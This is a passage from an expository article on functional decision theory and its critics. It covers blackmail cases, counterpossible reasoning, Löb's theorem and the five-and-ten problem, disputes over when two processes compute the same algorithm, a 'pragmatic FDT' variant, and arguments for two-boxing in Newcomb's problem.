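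The main example is Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and finds the program running will pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, which makes that agent a good target. An FDT agent weighs being blackmailed and paying against refusing and never having been threatened, so she refuses even if she has received the threat.

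Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. If the error rate is 0.09%, refusing has an expected cost of $900 and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. If the rate is above 0.1%, she pays. At the 0.09% rate, she may hold a letter that she knows was sent by mistake and still refuse, although this will now cost her $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because they think an agent should follow the reasoning that does best across the situations in which it might run.

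They also answer the objection that FDT agents are deluded in acting as if they could change mathematical functions and past events. They reply that a deterministic agent who follows CDT can only ever perform one act, yet she imagines performing others in order to choose. If she may do that, an FDT agent may imagine different outputs of her function. The parallel is incomplete, because a different act would conflict only with the history or laws of the agent's world, whereas a different output would conflict with mathematics.

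"Global" refers here to the scope of what the agent imagines. She asks what the entire universe would look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently, and chooses the output that goes with the best universe. In global causal decision theory, the term refers instead to the range of things evaluated, which includes dispositions and rules as well as acts.

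## Supposing that a fixed function had a different output

The outputs that an FDT agent imagines are hard to reason about because they can be mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a function returns "cooperate" on some input, there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. So when the agent compares her options, one of her suppositions is true and the others are impossible.

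A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" clause could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT depends on counterpossibles and that nobody has a satisfactory account of them. They describe this as the theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

### Why every such conditional comes out true

On Stalnaker and Lewis's standard semantics, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the A-worlds most similar to ours. If there are no A-worlds, the conditional is vacuously true, whatever C is. Suppose the FDT function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem. Because the function is fixed, there is no possible world where it returns "both boxes". Then "if it returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is true, and so is "if it returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would hold a million".

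This ruins the calculation of expected utility. If the agent knows which output is the real one, each of the four possible payoffs has probability 1 on the impossible supposition, and the sum is no longer an average:

Both boxes: $0 + $1,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 = $2,002,000

One box: $990,000

The calculation favours whichever output the function cannot return. If the function had returned "both boxes" instead, the same reasoning would have valued one box at $2,002,000 and both boxes at $11,000.

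Ordinary mathematical practice seems to support a semantics on which anything follows from an impossible supposition. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of the proof that there is no largest prime. Mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including the contradiction that ends the proof. He argues that if FDT's suppositions work like this, a different output would also mean that there is a round square in the box.

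Yudkowsky and Soares want an operator, written "true", that revises an agent's probabilities to represent a mathematical sentence as true even when it is false. They do not know how to define one, so they apply Pearl's do-operator to a graph that someone has already drawn. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They add that an FDT agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a prediction would differ if her output were different. The comparison with conjectures is imperfect because the mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may already have worked out that she will take one box and must still ask what taking both would lead to.

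### False arithmetic and broken probabilities

Even if counterpossibles are not all trivially true, and some impossible worlds are closer to ours than others, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the closest ones would suit FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If that sum fails, either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical statement is true, since everything follows from a contradiction. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, in both cases he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and with nothing of value in it. An FDT agent who imagined such worlds in Newcomb's problem would assign zero value to every output except the real one, so whatever her function returned would look best.

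Schwarz has a separate objection about probability. Let P* be the agent's probabilities after she supposes that her function returns "both boxes", when in fact it returns "one box". She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because if she began to doubt whether 0 = 1 she could not calculate anything. But the axioms entail that the function does not return "both boxes". This gives:

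P*(the function returns "both boxes") = 1

P*(the function does not return "both boxes") = 1

The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, but here they add up to 2. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of James Joyce's covers FDT. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. Schwarz points out that the incoherence matters here, because the theorem assumes that supposing something leaves the agent's probabilities coherent.

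The FDT graph avoids the contradiction by having a variable for the function's output but none for the axioms that determine it. The agent can therefore set that variable to any value and compute ordinary probabilities for the others. Whoever builds the graph must still decide which mathematical facts to leave out and which to let vary.

Schwarz also asks which other outputs should change when we suppose that one does. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another, and an agent facing the first problem considers what would happen if FDT returned A there. If its output in the second problem may change too, she might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for transparent Newcomb holds the other output fixed, but they do not derive this from a general account of counterpossibles.

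### Two readings of "the agent's algorithm"

One reply is that most agents don't need counterpossibles. Kocurek favours CDT but defends this reply in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He relies on an ambiguity that also appears in "the number of planets might have been seven". This is true if it means that there might have been seven planets (the *de dicto* reading), but false if it means that eight, the actual number of planets, might have been seven (the *de re* reading).

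"The agent's algorithm might have returned 'both boxes'" is ambiguous in the same way. Read de re, it is about the function she actually runs, so what it describes is impossible if that function returns "one box". Read de dicto, it is about whatever algorithm she has, and there are possible worlds with ordinary arithmetic where she has a different one.

Kocurek thinks the de dicto reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and the Smoking Lesion. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's algorithm were one that returned "both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

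Similarly, Schwarz sees no reason why an agent should not suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is an ordinary contingent claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a related proposal. They imagine an agent who goes through a list of alternative functions, asks how well she would do with each, and copies the best. The predictor models her actual function, which is the one that goes through the list. To keep the prediction consistent with her action, she must suppose that the predictor treats her actual function as if it behaved like the alternative, which is again a counterpossible. But this objection assumes that the predictor would still model the same function if she had a different one. If he instead models whatever function she has, he would model the alternative in a world where she had it.

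The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies is harder for the de dicto reading, and Kocurek does not include it among his cases. If the copy was made from the agent, a difference in her algorithm would have caused a difference in the copy's. But if two programmers who never met happened to write the same program, changing one program would not change the other. In that case, an agent who supposes only that her own algorithm is different should defect. Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to cover such cases, as shown by their example of calculators on opposite sides of the universe. To conclude that she should cooperate, the agent has to suppose something about the function that the two programs share.

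### When the two readings coincide

Kocurek identifies the assumption that makes counterpossibles unavoidable. Let δ name the function the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ stand for whichever function she uses in the world under consideration. Write P(X ‖ A) for the probability of X on the counterfactual supposition A. In slightly simplified form, his condition of Counterfactual Robustness is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ returns *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ returns *a*) = 1

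In words, the agent is certain that she would still be using δ, both on the supposition that her algorithm returned *a* and on the supposition that δ did. If so, supposing that her algorithm returned *a* makes her certain that δ returned *a*, and vice versa. Given some modest assumptions about supposition, every other proposition then has the same probability on both suppositions, so the two readings lead to the same advice.

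People rarely meet this condition. Most cannot observe their decision process well enough to know what function describes it, and they are unsure what function they would be using if they chose differently. Kocurek thinks an expected utility calculation should reflect this uncertainty, and the de dicto reading does so. He allows exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist so committed to a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended.

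The condition may suit an artificial agent better, because such an agent may have access to its own source code. Kocurek notes that FDT's defenders often discuss what FDT itself recommends, which suggests that they have in mind agents who know that FDT is their algorithm. But the agent must also hold that knowledge fixed while supposing a different output, and an agent that has read its own code could still suppose that its programmers had written something else. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without explanation, that under every supposition the agent remains certain that it follows FDT.

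Counterfactual Robustness also conflicts with Daniel Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, on which any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. When an agent supposes that her algorithm returned "both boxes", the supposition is true in some possible worlds where she has a different algorithm. Under Robustness, she must instead consider an impossible world where she has the same algorithm and it returns "both boxes".

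### Three accounts of counterpossibles

For agents who do meet the condition, Kocurek lists three families of accounts on which counterpossibles can be false. Newcomb's problem shows how they differ. Suppose the agent knows that her function is δ, that δ returns "one box", and that the predictor simulates δ with 99% accuracy. She wants to know whether the opaque box would probably be empty if δ returned "both boxes".

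Similarity accounts keep the standard semantics but add impossible worlds and rank them by closeness to ours. In one such world, δ returns "both boxes" in the agent's head and, with the usual accuracy, in the simulation, while everything else stays the same, so the box is probably empty. In another, δ returns "both boxes" in the agent's head but the simulation still shows "one box", so the million is there. Others, like MacAskill's, have no atoms. Impossible worlds need not obey logic, so one false statement about δ does not make every other falsehood true, and a defender can rank the atomless worlds as distant. FDT's answer follows if the closest world is the one where the simulation matches the agent, but if it is the one where they differ, the agent reasons as a causal decision theorist would.

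Other philosophers extend causal graphs to include nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. The FDT graph does this. Setting the node for δ's output to "both boxes" lowers the probability of the million to 0.01 and leaves the rest of arithmetic unchanged. It is hard to decide where the arrows go. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a graph should represent an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or one whose algorithm correlates with the agent's without referring to it. MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note until someone explains how to settle such questions. In comments on MacAskill's essay, the researcher Abram Demski replied that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He acknowledged that a method for learning causal structure might seem more plausible to obtain than a method for learning the structure FDT needs.

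The third family, which includes Kocurek's own work with Ethan Jerzak, doesn't require the agent to suppose false mathematics. To suppose that δ returned "both boxes", she reinterprets her words so that "δ" names a function that does return it. She then considers pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the sentence "δ returns 'both boxes'" true, and checks what is in the box. If she takes the new "δ" to be what both she and the simulation run, the box is probably empty. If she reinterprets only the description of her own program, the forecast stays the same and the million is probably there. Kocurek thinks this approach helps explain how people can know counterpossibles, since they can consider alternative meanings without insight into impossible worlds. He and Jerzak showed that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, it yields the same logic as impossible worlds.

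All three accounts prevent an impossible supposition from implying everything. They can all give FDT's answer in this case, but none requires it, because someone has to choose the ranking, the graph's arrows or the interpretation. Kocurek accepts that the choice depends on context and doubts that one ranking or graph works everywhere. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones yield the most utility in typical situations. That would require an agreed measure of success, but CDT and FDT measure it differently when there are predictors.

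### Keeping the probabilities coherent

Kocurek answers Schwarz's objection about probability by distinguishing how an agent uses logical words such as "not" in her own thinking from how a theorist uses them to describe her. The probability axioms belong to the theorist's language, where "not A" is true in exactly the worlds where A is not true. The agent's "not" may work differently in the impossible worlds she imagines.

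He writes ¬ and ∧ for the agent's "not" and "and", and − and ∩ for the theorist's. Suppose that the agent entertains an outright contradiction, A ∧ ¬A, and let P* be her resulting probabilities. Then:

P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1

P*(A ∩ −A) = 0

If an agent gives all her probability to worlds where her sentences "A" and "¬A" are both true, she is certain of both. No probability axiom fails, because in the theorist's language A has probability 1 and its negation, −A, has probability 0. In Schwarz's example, the agent may be certain both that δ returns "both boxes" and of a sentence in her own language that denies it. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the second sentence is not the theorist's negation of the first.

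This shows that P* can be a probability function. It does not restore the usual connection between probability and proof, since the agent can be certain of the axioms without being certain of everything that follows from them. It also does not settle whether Joyce's theorem covers FDT. Schwarz gives another reason to doubt that it does, namely that supposing an act should make the agent certain that she performs it, and this fails in blackmail cases. If FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably never make the threat, so the agent would probably never refuse.

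### Acting on what one can prove

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) that needs neither impossible worlds nor a graph. The agent and its environment are both programs, and the agent tries to prove statements of the form "if I output *a*, then the utility is *u*". The "if" is the plain logical one, so the statement is true whenever the agent does not output *a*. The agent therefore cannot rely on the statement's truth and acts only on what it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic.

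The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that some output leads to that outcome, and it returns the first output for which it finds one. If it finds none, it moves to the next outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this procedure to a case much like Mechanical Blackmail, in which a researcher has an artificial agent's source code and releases a costly virus only if he predicts that the agent will pay him to stop it. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. The procedure finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it does find a proof that refusing does, because the researcher's model of the agent would also refuse and he would not release the virus. The agent therefore refuses. Nobody has to identify in advance which parts of the environment run the agent's algorithm, because the proof establishes this.

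The approach has limits even when it works as intended. Checking whether a proof exists at all would take a device that no one can build, so Soares and Fallenstein offer the procedure as a definition of a good choice rather than a practical program. It also handles chance poorly, since there may be no proof of exactly what an output leads to. Opponents can also exploit it, as in a game that Vladimir Slepnev devised. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the numbers total 10 or less. A person who knows that UDT will predict her can write 9, and UDT then writes 1.

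### The five-and-ten problem

A simple choice between two banknotes shows how proof-based reasoning can go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The environment, U, pays whatever the agent, A, takes. The agent knows both programs and spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

"If A takes 5, U pays *x*, and if A takes 10, U pays *y*"

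If the agent finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Given enough time, it always takes $5, even though it looks as if it must take $10.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The argument applies this theorem with S as the statement "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

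1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof that $5 is better, and takes $5.
3. U therefore pays 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because a logical conditional with a false "if" clause is always true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The system can go through this reasoning itself, because it has the source code of both programs.
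6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The agent has not made a logical error. S is true, but only because the agent takes $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S spurious. More thinking does not correct it, because believing that taking $10 would pay nothing leads the agent to take $5, which makes S true.

If the agent searches for proofs of what its options lead to, starting with the shortest, it takes the $10 in the simple version, because it quickly proves that each note pays its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short. If the environment behaves the same way but is much harder to analyse, the spurious proof may be the shortest.

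### Leaving every option open

The procedure in Soares and Fallenstein avoids the problem when an agent applies it to itself. In the five-and-ten case, the agent starts with the best outcome, $10. If it could prove "if A takes 5, U pays 10", it might take $5 on that basis. U would then pay 5, and the proved statement would be false. No such proof exists if arithmetic proves only truths. "If A takes 10, U pays 10" can be proved directly from U's code, so the agent takes $10.

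Suppose the agent could prove that it will not choose some option. It could then prove that choosing this option leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false "if" clause. It would therefore choose the option, contrary to the first proof, unless it had already found another way to the best outcome. So the agent cannot be misled by proving in advance that it will not choose an option.

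Other versions include this safeguard as an explicit rule, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". For each option, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take that option. If it finds such a proof, it takes the option immediately. In an abstract that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in *New report* (2014), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concludes that only this rule guarantees optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. Later versions in modal logic do not need the rule as a separate step.

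Modal logic is the logic of necessity and possibility. In the modal versions of UDT, "necessary" means provable and "possible" means that no proof rules it out. Demski points out that such an agent has a well-defined set of possibilities to consider even though it is deterministic. An output that the agent will not give still counts as possible if the agent cannot prove that it will not give it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies the same logic to programs that can read each other's source code. If each program cooperates when it can prove that the other will, then a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

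These results hold for agents and environments simple enough to describe in the logic of provability. Even in these cases, an agent that plays chicken may be able to suppose that it takes an act it will not take only by also supposing that arithmetic proves it won't, which triggers the rule. If a payoff depends on what is provable, the agent can then misjudge the act's payoff.

Soares and Fallenstein also show that the procedure can fail when it evaluates a different agent. Their example is a program that always returns "low", in an environment where "high" gives 3, "medium" gives 2 and "low" gives 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program does not return "medium", and so, vacuously, that if it did, it would get 3. The procedure may then name "medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "high",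 and whether a rock with the word "low" written on it would count as an agent.

Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to inconsistency through Löb's theorem when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. An agent whose notion of proof did not obey Löb's theorem could not take the sixth step of the five-and-ten argument. It would still need a way to work out what would happen if it gave a different output.

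### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent might instead assign probabilities to its possible outputs and work out the expected utility given each one. If it is certain what it will do, every other output has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on those outputs are undefined (0/0). Demski and Garrabrant argue that adding a little uncertainty does not make the answers sensible. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so going right looks dangerous. An agent that goes left only for this reason has reasoned badly.

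Making the agent occasionally try each act, at moments it cannot predict, gives it real evidence about its options. But an unpredictable act can have different results from a settled habit. In one example, an employer who can read an applicant's source code wants to hire a security guard who will not steal. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, or the employer might not predict it, but an applicant who steals habitually will not seem trustworthy.

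Logical induction is a more developed way of handling uncertainty about mathematics. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities as reasoning continues. Demski regards it as a substantial reply to Schwarz's objection, because these probabilities keep many of the virtues of ordinary ones without requiring the agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. But he concedes that researchers had so far used it to define only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". An agent who uses this conditional asks what her output would be evidence for. She behaves more like an FDT agent in some problems, but not in general.

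Yudkowsky and Soares's example shows why an evidential conditional is not enough. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she takes the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. Uncertainty about her own algorithm lets her work out the evidential conditional, but she needs the counterfactual one to choose well.

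The lack of a proper account would seem damning to Demski if any rival theory could avoid the problem, but he argued that none could. EDT has to deal with agents that can prove what they will do, and he thought CDT was in the same position because physics is mathematics, so a different physical event would also be mathematically impossible. Another commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still define what would happen if its state suddenly changed, even though the change would break a physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument about CDT.

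## When two processes count as running the same function

Even if an agent can make sense of her function returning "both boxes" when it in fact returns "one box", she still has to know what else would be different. In FDT, this means knowing which other processes compute her function. In Newcomb's problem, which choice is better depends on whether her graph has an arrow from the function's output to the forecast. Taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both if the arrow is there, and $1,000 less if it isn't.

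She may be unsure whether the arrow belongs there. Let *r* be her probability that the predictor's method computes her function, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is independent of her output. As with the prisoner who might be a copy, taking one box is then better whenever *r* is above about 0.001, so ordinary uncertainty about the predictor's method rarely changes which choice is better. But *r* is meaningful only if there is a fact about whether the method computes her function, and in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

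### Calculators with reversed signs

MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign country that works like an ordinary one except that its minus signs are reversed. For 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the foreign machine adds the numbers and then negates the sum, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, both machines just add. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machine itself determines which description is right. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation. On one interpretation of its inputs and outputs, it runs the agent's algorithm and FDT recommends taking one box, but on another it runs a different algorithm and FDT recommends taking both.

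One commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the calculators are isomorphic, which is all FDT needs. Two functions are isomorphic if relabelling the inputs and outputs one for one turns the first into the second. Here the inputs stay the same and each output changes its sign. A simulation that prints "deux boîtes" where the agent would say "two boxes" also differs from her by a relabelling of outputs, so she can compare a world with "one box" and "une boîte" to a world with "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". The simulation's speed and power use also differ from hers, but this doesn't affect the payoffs.

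The example is also weak because the foreign calculator's display would be different if the sum had a different answer, whatever the minus sign means abroad. Under FDT, anything that reliably tracks the function's output gets an arrow, so the foreign calculator gets one on either interpretation.

MacAskill also gives a more general argument than the one about minus signs. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states. On these accounts, a single physical process runs many algorithms at once, because many such mappings usually exist. Some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm. If so, when she supposed that her function returned "both boxes", she would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and her choice could depend on whether it was better or worse. Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss the match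 as a coincidence, because they accept links between calculators that were built independently.

Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and he considers it one of the main obstacles to finding one. He offers two partial replies. First, Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and they could treat the agent's suppositions about her function the same way, although he admits that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. Second, people need facts about computation for other purposes. For example, it seems to him that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations take place in it, not on what it is made of. Anyone who denies that there are such facts must also give up this view of the mind. MacAskill could accept that consequence, and needing such facts does not give us a way to discover them.

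Demski also questions whether the links that FDT relies on are harder to learn than causal ones. A robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls both players than to work out that they run on separate computers. He adds that a robot that learned this from ordinary tests of causation would be right by accident, because nobody designed those tests to find such links.

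### Predictors who ignore the agent's reasoning

A predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. In MacAskill's examples, the predictor goes by the agent's nationality (Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both), knows how the agent has acted before, or has painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading of FDT, these links are merely statistical, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of possible predictors are of this sort. He objects that FDT was supposed to capture the intuition in favour of taking one box, and that this intuition never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

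Several commenters accept the recommendation and deny that it is a problem, as FDT's defenders had done for the predictor who looks at eye colour. Demski separates "evidential" Newcomb problems, where the agent's act is evidence about the box, from "functional" ones, where the forecast depends on her function. Transparent Newcomb is functional but not evidential. He expects other problems to be evidential but not functional, and thinks FDT's defenders would prefer to take both boxes in those. A MIRI employee similarly distinguishes features the agent controls by deciding, such as whether she takes one box, from features she does not, such as whether she is Scottish.

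EDT can give the same answer. Suppose the predictor always fills the box for Scots and never for the English. An English agent who knows this has no chance of the million whatever she does, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. She already knows from her nationality that the box is empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, just as the craving makes the choice uninformative in the tickle defence.

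Forecasts from past behaviour are harder to classify, because the agent's own function may have produced that behaviour. Suppose the predictor has watched her play 100 times, and in her last game he forecasts one box if she took one box in more than half of the earlier games. If she received the same input in every game, changing the function's output would change her record and therefore the forecast, so FDT recommends one box. If she can tell that this is the last game, her input is different, and the FDT formula changes only her output for that game. Her record stays the same, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

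Demski thinks that even a forecast from nationality might depend to some extent on the agent's function. Perhaps 10% of Scots, including the agent, take both boxes because they read a certain fairy tale as children. If her function had returned "one box", the others in this group might have taken one box too. Suppose the predictor forecasts whatever most Scots do. A shift of 10 percentage points would change the forecast if 55% of Scots take both boxes, since only 45% would remain, but not if 70% do, since 60% would still be a majority.

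He nevertheless agrees with MacAskill that FDT takes both boxes more often than its supporters would like, and says that some simple formal models confirm this. He treats it as a requirement for a future account of the theory's counterfactuals. Until someone provides that account, FDT's advice is clear only when the predictor either simulates the agent or uses a trait that her reasoning plainly does not affect.

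### Turning a lesion into a predictor

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, although FDT treats them very differently. He imagines a physical process, S, that tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. S works like the lesion in the Smoking Lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then has S act through another person, who examines S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. A defender of FDT would presumably now recommend taking one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that an intermediary makes such a difference, and asks what happens if the intermediary only partly understands what he is doing. If there is no intermediary and S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it is a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point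 reverse FDT's advice.

The MIRI employee doubts that the intermediary would change anything. In the simplest graph, S influences the agent's decision and not the other way round, even if somebody reads S. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes with or without the intermediary.

He and Demski reply to the gradual version that every theory based on expected utility has thresholds. A traveller comparing two hotels will switch when a tiny rise in price makes the first more expensive. Someone considering insurance will buy it when the risk reaches a certain level. CDT's advice can also switch when an agent becomes slightly more confident that one thing causes another.

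But in these examples, the options are almost equally good where the advice switches, so choosing the wrong one loses little. The same is true of FDT if the agent's probability *r* rises gradually. The advantage of taking one box then increases smoothly from −$1,000 to $979,000 and passes zero when *r* is about 0.001. But if a process either computes her function or does not, and she knows which, a tiny change in S could raise the advantage by $980,000 at once. CDT allows jumps of this size too, since a small break in a wire can disconnect a switch from a bomb, but physics explains why the break matters. FDT's defenders need either a comparable explanation or an account on which a process's dependence on a function comes in degrees.

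### Pragmatic FDT

A variant of the theory from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, sets aside the question of whether two algorithms are really the same. The agent instead looks for an isomorphism between her decision process and some other process that she can identify, test and benefit from. She follows four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is her baseline.
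2. She searches for isomorphisms between her own decision process and parts of the world that are likely to hold.
3. For each candidate, she finds the rule from inputs to outputs that would have the best results if the other process followed it too. She weights these results by the probability that the isomorphism holds, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
4. If the best rule she has found beats the baseline, she adopts it. If none does, she performs the act that CDT recommends.

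An agent can use ordinary methods to judge whether two processes compute the same function. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest to recognise, followed by identical code on different machines. Two programs can also compute the same function by different methods, as two sorting algorithms do. The processes only need to match in what matters for the decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, for example, it is enough to know that either both will cooperate or both will defect. When the agent can't look inside a process, she can test it on many inputs, looking for one where its output differs from hers. She can also use randomised trials to find out whether a predictor tracks people's decisions or something merely correlated with them.

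Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the million is equally likely to be there or not. CDT recommends both boxes, which gives her a baseline of $501,000. She then investigates the predictor and becomes 90% sure that his simulation matches her decision process. For simplicity, assume that if it does match, his forecast is certain to be right:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $950,000

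Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $501,000 = $51,000

The better rule is to take one box. It beats the baseline, so she adopts it.

A different predictor checks whether she has a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. An isomorphism would have to link her decision to her gene, and to confirm it she would need to see the gene change with her decision. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.0001:

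One box: 0.0001 × $1,000,000 + 0.9999 × $500,000 = $500,050

Both boxes: 0.0001 × $1,000 + 0.9999 × $501,000 = $500,950

Neither beats $501,000, so she sticks with CDT's advice to take both boxes and hopes she has the right gene. The 99.9% correlation does not appear in the calculation.

Pragmatic FDT's advice changes suddenly, and more than once, and each change corresponds to a change in what the agent can gain from the link. She takes both boxes when the predictor uses her nationality, and usually also when he is a shrewd but imperfect judge of character. She takes one box when he simulates her. But if she can reliably tell whether she is in the simulation, her best rule is to take one box there and both in reality, which gets her $1,001,000.

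The approach has several drawbacks. The right choice for an agent depends on which isomorphisms she can find, so two agents who face the same predictor may rightly choose differently. An agent who misses a real match falls back on CDT. She leaves the economy out of her calculations because nobody has found a match with it that she could use, but this does not show that none exists. Step 3 still requires her to suppose that a fixed process gives an output it may not actually give. She does this by following a set procedure rather than a theory of impossible worlds, and a predictor who rewarded her for choosing her second-best option could defeat that procedure.

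Another drawback of step 4 is that its baseline leaves out the isomorphism even when the agent is confident that it holds. Suppose she is again 90% sure of the simulation but starts out 99.95% sure that the million is there. Her baseline for both boxes is then $1,000,500, while one box is worth $999,950 under step 3. She therefore takes both boxes, although that choice is worth only $100,950 under step 3.

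### Predictors that someone could build

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends CDT by describing how a predictor could work in practice. A realistic predictor would sort people into categories, perhaps by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they had taken a philosophy course. To find out how people in each category tend to choose, he would put a sample of them through what they believed was a real Newcomb problem. This would involve deceiving them about his record but would not require any new technology.

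In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, he correctly predicts 73% of those who take one box and 89% of those who take both. To be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, he can forecast one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. He is then right 77% of the time whichever choice people make. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

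An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that this is feasible. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. Neal points out that this figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, since they tested it on the same 40 people they used to choose it.

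For EDT and CDT to disagree, the agent must also be ignorant of her category or of how people in it tend to choose. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill's nationality predictor therefore creates a conflict between them only if he keeps his method or his statistics secret.

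Neal argues for taking both boxes by way of a simpler problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. He fills the opaque box for every participant if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves it empty for every participant if most would take both. The agent knows that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and thinks the two equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, taking one box is evidence that she belongs to the majority:

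P(million | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, the probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.2 if she takes both boxes, so EDT recommends taking one. But all the participants find the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the usual objection that people who take both end up poorer is false here.

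Neal then returns to individual forecasts with the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the agent doesn't know which. Neal argues that if she knew how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real.

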